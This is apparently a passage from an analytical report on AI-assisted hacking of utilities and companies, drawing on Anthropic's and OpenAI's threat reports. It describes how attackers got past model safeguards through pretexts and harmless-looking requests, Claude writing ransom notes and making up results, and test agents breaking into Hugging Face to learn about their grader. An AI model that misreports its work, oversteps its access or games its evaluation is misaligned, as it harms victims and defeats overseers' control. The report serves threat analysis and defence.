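The plant was probably a small gas-fired one that runs when the grid is short of power. A government source said it was too small to be legally required to notify the government of cyber activity, according to IET's *Iranian hackers infiltrate and shut down UK power plant*. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026), following The Telegraph, says the incident was reported to Britain's NCSC, while The Irish Times understood that the centre had received no reports of outages from regulated operators. Both accounts may be true, because an owner outside the regulations could have reported it voluntarily.

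Staff worked for four days to restore the plant, Ynetnews reports, citing The Telegraph. It isn't known what they had to repair, or whether the attackers stopped the generator or the owner shut it down as a precaution. The work may have taken longer than Braham's couple of hours because it was less urgent. A town needs water the same day, but the owner of a backup generator in July may be able to wait for a specialist.

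Losing one small generator hardly matters to a national grid, but SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026) raises the more serious possibility that attackers could do the same to many at once. In a hypothetical case where each small plant produces 10 megawatts, shutting down 200 together would remove 2,000 megawatts, about as much as a large power station produces. Each plant would be too small for the law to require anyone to report the shutdown to the government.

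Markus Mueller of the industrial security firm Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the American and British incidents, according to Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026). He also said that nobody had disclosed the type of plant or the devices involved. Unit 42's later list of British and energy targets is consistent with his view about the attackers but does not identify the plant as a victim.

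There is no public evidence that the attackers used AI against the generator. Outsiders cannot judge whether they did, because neither the attack route nor the equipment has been disclosed.

### The suspicion that AI was involved

The FBI, the EPA and CISA did not mention AI in their July alerts about the water attacks. The suspicion that AI was used arose after five agencies warned on 19 August (in AA26-231A) about AI-written scripts aimed at Siemens controllers. Axios wrote the following week that the scripts targeted a device that had "played a key role" in the attacks on water systems.

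That is true of PLCs in general but not of the specific manufacturer. The FBI had seen the July behaviour only on Rockwell's controllers, which communicate differently from Siemens', so a script written for one would not work on the other. The same attackers may be working on both, but nobody has published evidence of it.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, went further in its newsletter, writing that Iranian hackers "are suspected of using AI" against infrastructure in both countries. It based this on the Siemens warning, the news of the British plant and the experts' view that one group might be behind both sets of attacks. But the Siemens warning named no attacker, and the British case has no known connection to AI. OpenAI has reported that CyberAv3ngers used ChatGPT, which makes it plausible that the group would use AI again but isn't evidence that it did so in July.

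The number of victims isn't evidence of AI either, because an ordinary script can make the same two changes to a hundred controllers of the same model. The attackers may well have asked a chatbot to help write one, but so far this is a weakly supported suspicion.

### Why automation could make small utilities worth attacking

Twelve days before the attacks in Minnesota, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published *America's Sewer Systems Are Surprisingly Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks* (2026), which seemed to predict them. According to the paper, the US has about 170,000 drinking-water and wastewater systems and no national control room. An attacker had to work through the systems one at a time, and each success might inconvenience a few thousand people. The foundation calls this "a tax levied on attacker labor" and believes it protected the sector for decades.

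The equipment varies much less than its owners do. Of 713 official advisories on flaws in industrial products used in the sector since 2010, more than half concerned products from Siemens, Rockwell, Schneider Electric and ABB. What an attacker learns at one utility is therefore often useful at the next. AI agents suit work that repeats the same steps on targets too small to justify a person's time, so they remove most of the effort of attacking utilities one by one. Defenders still have to work utility by utility, because each one has to find its own equipment, test its own patches and arrange its own shutdown.

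To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attacker works 2,000 hours a year and needs 20 hours to find and disrupt each utility. He can attack 100 utilities a year. If an AI agent cuts the work to two hours per utility, he can attack 1,000.

Faster attacks also make smaller towns worth targeting. Suppose an attacker's time costs his employer $50 an hour, and the employer values a disruption at 20 cents for each resident affected. An attack that takes 20 hours costs $1,000, so it is worthwhile only against towns of more than 5,000 people. If it takes two hours, it costs $100 and the threshold falls to 500 people. Braham, with 1,700 people, would be worth attacking only at the lower cost.

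The calculation assumes that AI speeds up every part of the job equally, which is unlikely. Suppose research, breaking in and writing scripts take 15 of the 20 hours, and watching how the plant responds takes the other five. If the agent cuts the 15 hours by 90% but saves none of the five, each utility takes six and a half hours, and the attacker manages about 300 a year, which is three times as many as before rather than ten. An attacker who doesn't care what happens to the plant can skip the watching, so automation helps crude attacks more than careful ones.

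Weak security explains the July attacks at least as well as the foundation's argument does. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the attackers had gone after small utilities with internet-exposed controllers and default passwords, in Minnesota as in earlier attacks in March, and called it "very low-hanging fruit". The FBI and EPA described attackers turning on passwords as well as changing them, which suggests that some controllers had none. Targets like these already took almost no labour to attack. In the foundation's own account of 2023, CyberAv3ngers reached Aliquippa, a brewery and an aquatics centre with one search and one password.

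Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 400 controllers of one model are exposed and attacking each one by hand takes half an hour. One person would need 200 hours, or five working weeks. With AI it might take 20 hours. A state at war can easily spare someone for five weeks, so the attack happens with or without AI. The number of exposed controllers limits the scale of the attack, and AI doesn't increase that number.

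The timing also supports this view. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) noted in April that Iran-affiliated hackers were already attacking water and energy controllers before the advanced bug-finding abilities of models such as Claude Mythos Preview were widely available. Weaker models were available by then, though. Mueller argues that attackers once had to buy a controller or study its manuals before attacking it, and that AI shortens this preparation. But changing an address on a well-documented controller already took little preparation.

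The foundation is probably right about what comes next. As utilities disconnect their modems and set passwords, the targets that take only half an hour will disappear. Attackers will be left with systems that each take considerable work, such as a contractor's neglected portal or an unusual network, and an AI agent can save most of that work. A wave of attacks on many small utilities with different equipment and weaknesses would be better evidence for the argument than the July attacks, in which, as far as anyone has shown, the attackers repeated one technique on one family of controllers.

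### Project Watershed 250

On 31 August the White House and Texas launched Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot to help water utilities find and fix their weaknesses. The Center for AI Safety thought it was probably a response to the July attacks, but the White House said it had been in development since the previous year, according to Strategic Partnerships. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) adds that similar efforts for other sectors were in preparation.

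Utilities that join pay nothing for an assessment of their systems, hands-on help with repairs and what Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot* calls emerging defensive measures. Government Technology's *Texas Cyber Command Joins Federal Water Sector Cybersecurity Pilot* reports that Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, Dragos and the AI developer Reflection AI are among the companies taking part. Some of their tools use AI, and all of the companies could gain customers from a national programme.

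The hands-on repairs may matter more than the AI. A model can find an exposed controller in minutes, but somebody has to drive to the pump station, work out who installed the modem and make sure the pump still runs after the modem is removed. For this reason, the Foundation for American Innovation wants most of the money to go to people, especially travelling specialists who each serve many small utilities. Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems. If each needed two days of a specialist's time, which is a guess and perhaps a low one, the state would need about 74 people working 200 days each to visit them all in a year. A state of 31 million people could manage that, but a six-month pilot is likely to provide far fewer.

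By early December, a little over halfway through the pilot, no results had appeared. CyberScoop's *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector* reports that the pilot aims to "find out what works", and officials want to extend it to other states if it succeeds. The number of utilities assessed would be easy to publish but a poor measure of success. A more useful measure would be how many exposed controllers the pilot took off the internet, and how many of those were still disconnected six months later, after the next contractor had visited.

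## Anthropic's reports of extortion and espionage with Claude

After the July attacks, investigators found altered controllers but almost no sign of whether the attackers had used AI. Anthropic's logs, by contrast, usually show what Claude did but much less about what happened to the victims.

### The extortion of 17 organisations

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. According to its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Anthropic had reported this case but not yet the espionage campaign when Axios wrote about factories, hospitals and power grids that October.

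The criminal got past Claude's safeguards by misrepresenting the purpose of the work, and gave Claude a file of standing instructions on how he liked to operate. Claude then scanned thousands of remote-access systems and sorted the possible entry points by country and technology. He chose victims opportunistically, so an emergency service could become a target just because it had an exposed device.

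Inside a network, Claude picked out the important servers, collected passwords and helped the criminal move through it. It also disguised his tools so that antivirus software wouldn't detect them, and tried other disguises when the first ones failed. Then it copied and sorted the stolen data, which included patient records, bank details and export-controlled documents.

The extortion needed the most judgement. Claude analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to ask for. A criminal working alone would need days to read the accounts of 17 organisations, and many would pick a round number instead. Claude also wrote ransom notes that quoted the victims' financial figures and threatened them with their industry's regulations. The notes gave victims 48 to 72 hours to pay. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher. Claude also drew up "profit plans"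 with other ways to make money from the data, such as selling it or blackmailing the people named in it.

Unlike ransomware gangs, the criminal didn't encrypt his victims' files, so a hospital could go on using its records. Anthropic reported no interruption to patient care or emergency calls, and didn't say how many victims paid. But he could probably have done more damage. Anthropic published a simulated version of a report Claude wrote for him after one break-in, and it lists destroying the backups and encrypting the whole network among the things his access allowed.

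Anthropic banned his accounts, began building an automated detector for this kind of activity, and passed technical details to partners.

### The espionage campaign

A month after that report, in mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a larger operation and spent ten days working out its extent. The operators targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms only "a handful" of successful break-ins. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002, but published no evidence for this. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

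The group had built its own agentic framework around Claude Code. The framework divided the job among several copies of Claude, much as ARTEX later divided its work among several agents, and it could work on multiple targets at once. As in the extortion case, the operators got past the safeguards by lying about the purpose of the work. This worked until their sustained activity exposed them.

Claude mapped a target's systems, looked for a flaw, wrote an exploit and tested it. It then wrote up its findings and waited for a person to approve the attack. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work.

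After getting in, Claude collected passwords and worked out which systems each one opened. At one technology company, it searched the databases, pulled out proprietary information and sorted it by its value to a spy. Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes on the task. Claude kept notes throughout, so one operator could take over from another. Anthropic also saw signs that the group passed its access on to other teams for longer-term spying.

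People chose the targets and decided when to move from looking at a system to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take and keep. In a shorter account of the case, Anthropic estimates that each campaign needed perhaps four to six such decisions.

### What the 80 to 90% measures

Anthropic says Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work of scanning, breaking in, spreading through networks and copying data. It estimated the share from the operation's pace, request volume and activity patterns. It published no formula, so outsiders can't tell whether it was counting requests, hours or tasks. In its shorter account, Anthropic says AI performed 80 to 90% of "the campaign", which is a bigger claim because a campaign also includes building the framework and deciding whom to spy on.

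Claude's share of the work in an attack doesn't measure its share of the difficulty. Suppose Claude tries 900 stolen passwords on a company's systems, and a person then takes a minute to decide which of five databases is worth copying. Claude has taken more than 99% of the actions, but the person's decision may matter more than all of them.

Anthropic's examples don't quite match its estimate of a 10 to 20% human share. Two minutes of review for an hour of Claude's work is about 3% of the total time, and twenty minutes for six hours is about 5%. Either people did much more elsewhere, for instance in starting the campaigns, or the estimate measures something other than time.

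Anthropic cites speed as part of its evidence that Claude acted autonomously, but it has changed its description of that speed. TechRepublic's *Anthropic* quoted the company as saying that the AI made "thousands of requests per second". The company's page now describes thousands of requests, often multiple per second, which could be a thousand times slower. Even at the slower rate, Claude can't merely have been advising a person at a keyboard, because nobody can read several answers a second. But ordinary scanning programs have worked faster than that for decades, and speed alone is not evidence of good decisions.

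Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check every result it claimed. A program can check a password by trying to log in with it, but judging whether a document is secret takes someone who knows the subject. That person's time limits how many targets the group can handle, however many copies of Claude it runs.

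False reports from an AI agent would be a bigger problem for someone attacking a water utility. If the agent reports that it has disabled the low-level alarm on a tank, the attacker can't check without risking setting it off. Anthropic called false reports an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That was true of the models of September 2025, and nobody has published a comparable account of how often the newest models give their operators false reports.

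### The dispute over the campaign

The report drew considerable scepticism. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported that specialists disagreed about how autonomous the operation had been.

The most practical complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. Other organisations can search their own records for these traces of an attack, such as network addresses, domain names and the fingerprints of malicious files. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant, Kostas T, who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". The security researcher Kevin Beaumont also criticised the omission, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

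Anthropic had notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and had shared information with the authorities and industry partners. The critics were right on this point, because these steps help the targets Anthropic knew about but not an organisation that the same group attacked with another company's model. They also leave outside researchers unable to check Anthropic's account.

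Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted Claude's reported autonomy. In remarks to Ars Technica, repeated in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he asked why models would give these attackers what they want 90% of the time when other people can't get the same results. But Anthropic's figure measures the share of the work Claude did, not how often that work succeeded. Claude broke into only a handful of about 30 targets and invented some of its results, which sounds much like other users' experience.

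Later evidence has undermined other sceptics' argument, reasonable in November 2025, that agents still needed human help to carry out tasks with many steps and were not much more effective than decades-old hacking tools. In Monterrey, the AI tools did the vast majority of the technical work, Cybersecurity Dive reports, and the evidence came from the attacker's own files rather than from Anthropic. Dragos found that Claude turned the attacker's basic software for controlling hacked machines into a professional version within two days, and recognised the link to the industrial side within hours of entering the office network. Together with the later ARTEX campaigns, this makes Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 much more believable, though it can't confirm the percentage.

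Both sides agree that the group used ordinary tools. Beaumont said the attackers "aren't inventing something new", and Anthropic wrote that they relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration-testing programs, such as network scanners and password crackers. This reassured the sceptics, because defenders know how to recognise such programs, but Anthropic concluded that if the attackers' advantage lies in how they connect common tools to a model, others can soon copy it.

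Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Daniel Card, a cybersecurity researcher, called the report a "marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the US senator Chris Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. Anthropic did stand to gain, since it sells AI and ended the report by urging security teams to use it. But it also disclosed that attackers had fooled its safeguards and that Claude had made up results, which a company writing an advertisement would hardly have included. Meta also had an interest in the argument, because it gave its own models away and strict rules could have stopped it from doing so.

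Anthropic was more cautious in conversation than in its report's summary, which calls the attack "largely executed without human intervention". CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that the company and outside experts agreed that effective AI-driven attacks still require skilled people. The article also wrongly says the hackers breached at least 30 organisations, counting every target as a victim.

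### The 832 banned accounts

The two cases were exceptional, so they can't show what most people who misuse Claude do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a broader study published in June 2026 by three Anthropic employees (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared the activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

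Most users were preparing for attacks. Some 67% of the accounts used Claude to help write malware, and about 65% used it to make files harder to recognise or analyse. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, going from one compromised computer to others on the same network. An attacker who has broken into a utility's office computers has to do this to reach the pumps.

These percentages describe the 832 accounts, not misuse of Claude in general. Anthropic banned more accounts, but the study includes only those with enough detail to analyse. It also counts each account as a separate actor, although one person may hold several.

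Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for what is known about the actor, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. They added rather than multiplied because multiplying would give a score of zero whenever one component was missing. Somebody who builds working malware but has no known victim would count as no risk. The drawback of adding is that a high score doesn't mean an attack is likely to succeed.

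Between the first and second half of the year, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also point to more users asking for help inside networks they had already entered. Their scoring gives extra weight to these requests, so the rise is better evidence that people's requests changed than that the number of successful attacks grew.

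The study also helps explain why GTG-1002 stood out. It got the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts. Its advantage was a framework that joined the techniques together and let Claude choose the next step. Using many techniques is no longer a sign of skill. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

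### The September 2026 report

Anthropic published its next collection of cases on 10 September 2026, a few weeks after the August warnings about infrastructure. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) calls it the company's most detailed account of misuse so far. The collection covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes propaganda, surveillance and biological research as well as hacking.

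Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the way of working the company had reported in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The report describes a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a known state group; criminals it believes to be affiliates of the extortion gang ShinyHunters; Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates; and a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media.

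Attackers also gave Claude more of the work that used to slow them down. The Russian group's agents checked whether security products detected its malware, and if one did, they rewrote the malware and retested it until it went undetected. Attackers normally have to spend time replacing malware once a security firm identifies it, but this group had automated that work. Anthropic says such attackers can now outpace defenders, "at least in theory".

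The Chinese-speaking group had Claude search for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment around the clock, even while its members were away. One of these searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In its own laboratory, the group confirmed several flaws in a major security product. The criminal of 2025 had broken into his 17 victims one at a time, but the extortionists found a way to reach many victims together. After breaking into one software provider, an affiliate took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

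Autonomy varied a great deal. Some people only asked Claude to help write malware. Others had it run commands inside a victim's network but chose each target themselves, and a few left agents to attack several victims for hours or days with very little supervision. Even then, people mostly decided whom to attack and how to profit from it, and reviewed the results. Anthropic notes that in several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. More autonomy makes attacks cheaper and more numerous, but the damage from each attack depends on what the attacker reaches and wants.

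WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports the company's claim that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills. Anthropic's cases only partly support this. Russian state hackers and established extortionists were capable before they had Claude, and one of the Chinese-speaking students had been an intern at a security company. The activist's case supports the claim best. Working alone, he got into at least 14 of the 42 organisations he was tracking, and with Claude's help he exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. But Anthropic doesn't report what he could do without AI, and he had also built his own tool for finding exposed keys. Anthropic also describes its cases as the most notable ones rather than typical ones. They are strong evidence that one person can now do the work of a team, but weaker evidence that a beginner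 can.

Anthropic banned the accounts it could connect to each operation, but the activist's case shows the limits of banning accounts. For a month he ran his campaign entirely on API keys, the secret codes that let a program use Claude, that he had stolen from Anthropic's customers. The customers paid for his requests, which were mixed with their own. Cancelling a stolen key interrupts the customer's service and stops the attacker only until he finds another key. In one of the report's biological cases, a banned operator returned within days.

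The report is more useful to defenders than the November 2025 one because Anthropic now publishes indicators of compromise for several of its hacking cases. This partly answers Kostas T and Beaumont, but it comes too late to help the organisations that GTG-1002 may have attacked.

All the hacking cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have tighter safeguards. The report therefore shows what attackers achieved with models already some way behind the best.

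### Whether anyone went after industrial systems

These reports barely mention industrial equipment. Guru and colleagues write that GTG-1002 compromised "critical infrastructure targets", a phrase missing from the original account of the campaign, but they don't name a sector. The US government counts chemical manufacturing, banking and information technology as critical infrastructure, so the phrase fits the targets Anthropic had already listed and doesn't necessarily mean a power company. Neither account suggests that the group looked for industrial controllers.

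The ShinyHunters case in the September report comes closer. The hackers broke into an energy company and claimed that they could remotely control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Extortionists have reason to exaggerate, and Anthropic doesn't confirm that the hackers could do this or report that they tried. The possibility still deserves attention because a home charger often draws about 7 kilowatts, so switching off 10,000 of them together would remove 70 megawatts of demand from the grid at once. An attacker could do that through the company's ordinary customer software, without access to a power station or knowledge of how one works.

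In another case, a user with links to Iran was gathering public information about US Navy ships in the region and had Claude list known flaws in satellite terminals, communications equipment and industrial control products on board. Anyone can look up such flaws, and Anthropic reports no attempt to use them. The Chinese-speaking group's roughly 50 targets included organisations in energy, health care and manufacturing, but the break-ins Anthropic describes were at an education company, a retailer and a government agency.

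The clearest attempt to use Claude against an industrial system is still the failed login in Monterrey. Dragos says in its account of that case that its investigations had found no attackers with autonomous AI capable of breaking into and disrupting infrastructure. Anthropic's cases are consistent with that. The attackers mostly wanted data they could sell, publish or pass to a government, and they could get it from office computers and cloud accounts.

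## OpenAI's reports, and the models no company can watch

In Anthropic's best-known cases, attackers had Claude carry out much of the hacking. The hackers in OpenAI's reports mostly asked ChatGPT for information, code or text and used the answers elsewhere, so OpenAI saw less of what they did next.

OpenAI began publishing these reports in February 2024, when it and Microsoft disclosed accounts they linked to five state-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). That total includes networks used for propaganda and fraud as well as hacking.

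### What hackers asked ChatGPT for

OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes a suspected Chinese group that used ChatGPT to research software vulnerabilities while sending phishing emails to governments and OpenAI employees. OpenAI identified the accounts with help from what it calls a credible source, so the group's questions to ChatGPT may not have been enough to identify it.

Others used ChatGPT to write and debug code. In the October 2025 report, a Russian-speaking operator with several accounts was developing malware to control victims' computers remotely and steal their passwords. ChatGPT refused his plainly malicious requests. He then asked for separate pieces of code that also have legitimate uses, and OpenAI thinks he probably assembled them himself. Some of his requests required deep knowledge of Windows, while others were for automating chores such as filling in job applications.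 He kept returning to the same code, which looked to OpenAI like ongoing development rather than occasional testing. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) had described a similar Russian-speaking malware developer four months earlier.

A Chinese-speaking group used ChatGPT mainly to write phishing emails and to develop tools and malware. Its targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities and think tanks. The group had ChatGPT draft short, polite emails in Chinese, English and Japanese from invented academics or conference organisers, then asked it to adjust the tone or swap in regional terms. The language was good, but the operators left implausible contact details in the signatures. They also discussed fine details of encrypting their malware's messages, but used a simple key that never changed.

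Few of these requests look criminal by themselves. OpenAI says a meaningful share of the activity falls into a "gray zone", where translating a text or modifying a program may or may not be innocent, so the company looks for patterns in how an account behaves. This takes longer than refusing a single request, and the user gets answers in the meantime.

### CyberAv3ngers' questions about industrial controllers

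The OpenAI case most closely related to infrastructure dates from October 2024, when the company banned accounts that appeared to belong to CyberAv3ngers, the Iran-linked group that had attacked a pumping station near Aliquippa the year before. Here too, a credible source had helped identify the users.

According to OpenAI's *CyberAv3ngers* (2024), the accounts asked for the default usernames and passwords for various PLCs and other equipment, such as an industrial router. They also asked which industrial routers and PLCs are common in Jordan, and which electricity companies and contractors work there. Some requests also suggested an interest in Central Europe.

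The account holders also used ChatGPT to help with short programs, some of which used public penetration-testing tools to look for vulnerable systems automatically. They asked for one program that communicates over Modbus, a widely used standard for exchanging data with industrial equipment, though engineers often need such programs too. They also asked what to do after breaking into a computer, such as how to collect passwords from it.

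In the invented town, answers like these would help attackers find the utility, recognise its controller and perhaps log in. They wouldn't reveal how the plant works, and OpenAI lists no question about any particular plant. OpenAI doesn't report any later attack in Jordan, but it can't tell from its logs whether anyone tried the passwords, because the logs end with ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT gave the group no new ability, resource or information, only "limited, incremental capabilities" that public tools without AI could also provide. Much of the activity was asking questions that an attacker would once have typed into a search engine.

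That judgement is probably right, but it is less reassuring to utilities than it sounds. OpenAI was assessing whether the answers contained anything new, and an attacker can get in with an old password if nobody has changed it. CyberAv3ngers had broken into Aliquippa's controller with a default password, so a list of default passwords would have given the group most of what it needed for another such attack.

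The questions also helped defenders. Earlier public reports had focused on the group's interest in industrial controllers, but the group also used its accounts to ask about flaws in file-transfer software, internet telephony and a server-management tool. OpenAI named these products, which gave their users a reason to check for patches.

### Whether the help is still incremental

OpenAI reached the same judgement a year later, in October 2025, when it reported no new tactics and no evidence that its models had given hackers novel abilities. Scripps News quotes Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, as saying every case had involved "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities".

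OpenAI's main threat reports of 2026 don't repeat that verdict on hacking because they deal with other kinds of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers fraud, propaganda and a small set of accounts that drafted suspicious emails to American officials. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two Chinese propaganda campaigns. One concerned the power grid, but only spread complaints that data centres were raising electricity bills. The report of 8 October dealt with a Russian propaganda operation in Latin America and a set of fake Iranian journalists, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The October 2025 report appears to be the last in the series to examine hacking groups.

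The 2026 reports do give some evidence of how much AI adds to propaganda. A user linked to a Russian network had ChatGPT write seven posts from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 and came from an account with 827 followers. The size of the audience probably mattered more than who or what had written the posts. A working exploit doesn't need followers, so this finding doesn't show how much AI adds to hacking.

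OpenAI described the threat in stronger terms outside the series, in a cybersecurity plan published in April 2026. It wrote that attackers were using AI to automate reconnaissance, speed up malware development and run larger operations, and that they "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm". This is consistent with the earlier verdict, because a model that only makes known methods faster can still increase the damage if attackers use the time they save to attack more victims.

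Other investigators have described two cases of people using OpenAI's products in real break-ins. In June 2026, researchers described an attacker who had used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Rankiteo's *OpenAI and Anthropic* says he was low-skilled and breached 14 companies. He often gave only vague instructions and left the agents to plan the steps. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* reports that Claude did most of the work, while Codex helped with research, reviewed reports and sorted the compromised machines by importance.

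The other case came to light when the security firm CyCraft found thousands of screenshots on a public shared drive, some as recent as February 2026. They belonged to a Chinese start-up of about ten people that sold hacking tools to at least four groups for roughly $44,500 to $74,000. During an attack on a Western think tank, hackers copied an employee's database of Signal messages and asked ChatGPT to help build software to decrypt it. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, doesn't say whether the decryption worked. In both cases ChatGPT or Codex handled a limited task within a larger attack, much as GPT models had sorted the stolen data in Monterrey.

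OpenAI's models can do far more than these cases show. In July 2026, agents the company was testing broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face without being told to. They were looking for information about the system that graded their tests. According to the Center for AI Safety, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, and they divided the work into eight parts. The break-in was a failure of OpenAI's controls, not misuse by hackers, but it is better evidence of what a hacker could get from such a model than the questions CyberAv3ngers asked in 2024.

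In a post written after November 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach a "High" level of hacking ability. A model qualifies if it can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites that are meant to have real-world effects. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes on the UK institute's hardest range suggest that this assumption was right. "Incremental" may still fairly describe hackers' known misuse of ChatGPT, but it no longer describes what OpenAI's models could do for a hacker who got past the safeguards.

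### What an account ban can't stop

A banned user keeps his skills, his tools and any code he has already copied, and he can open another account. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that when OpenAI acted against a scam network in the Cambodian town of Poipet in August 2026, it banned the existing accounts and blocked new registrations. Blocking registrations makes it harder for banned users to return, but they can disguise where they are.

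OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, but both Chinese propaganda groups in its June report got in through VPNs, which make a user appear to be somewhere else. Russian users did the same, according to *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

An attacker may not need his own account. The one who breached 14 companies took over existing Claude installations, including a software developer's. Across all his sessions, Claude raised only nine policy violations and Codex one. His requests resembled those of a legitimate security researcher, which made him harder for an AI company to notice and ban.

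Attackers can also use several companies' models, so each company sees only part of the operation. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI said investigators get "just a glimpse" of how such people use any one model, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). In 2024 OpenAI disrupted a propaganda operation it called A2Z. The people behind it later appeared in a case that Anthropic exposed, and OpenAI recognised them only because Anthropic had published enough detail.

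In a propaganda case described in the February 2026 report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, he asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. If he hadn't come back, OpenAI wouldn't have known that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. His reports mentioned that the wider effort ran Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own computers. They also described hundreds of staff, so people may have written the plan without AI.

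DeepSeek and Qwen are open-weight models, meaning their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model uses to produce its answers. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and train it further so that it refuses less. The developer then has no record of the questions and no account to cancel. It can release a safer version later, but it can't take back the copies people already have.

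Many attackers rent access to such a model from a company that hosts it. The APT28 malware, for example, used one through Hugging Face. The hosting company could keep logs and cut off a customer, so someone can sometimes monitor how these models are used. But this depends on the company looking for abuse, and a customer it cuts off can often rent the same model elsewhere. That isn't possible with ChatGPT or Claude, whose developers control every authorised copy.

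The strongest open-weight models need expensive hardware to run privately, and smaller ones make more mistakes. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm, had not recorded any attack involving Kimi K3, a powerful model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and believes hackers find it too expensive to run. Its chief analyst, Charles Li, told Bloomberg that Chinese hackers want Western models but have to work much harder to get past their safeguards. Refusals and bans therefore seem to push some attackers towards weaker models, which helps even if it doesn't stop them.

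Some hackers still make the effort to deceive an AI model. TeamT5 found that a group called Slime22, after breaking into a Taiwanese technology company, set up Kali, a well-known collection of penetration-testing tools. The group got Claude Code to move through the company's systems with these tools by posing as an engineer doing a security test.

Using a weaker model hinders an attacker trying to get past a well-defended network, but hardly affects one looking for PLCs with default passwords, because the necessary information is in public manuals. The utilities most exposed to crude attacks therefore gain the least from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards.

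Banning a group's accounts also stops investigators from seeing what it is doing. If CyberAv3ngers had put its questions about Jordan to a model on its own computer, OpenAI would have had no list of products to publish. So if OpenAI's reports include fewer accounts, attackers might have moved elsewhere rather than given up on AI. OpenAI still has good reason not to leave a hacker's account open for long, since it would be helping the hacker while it watched.

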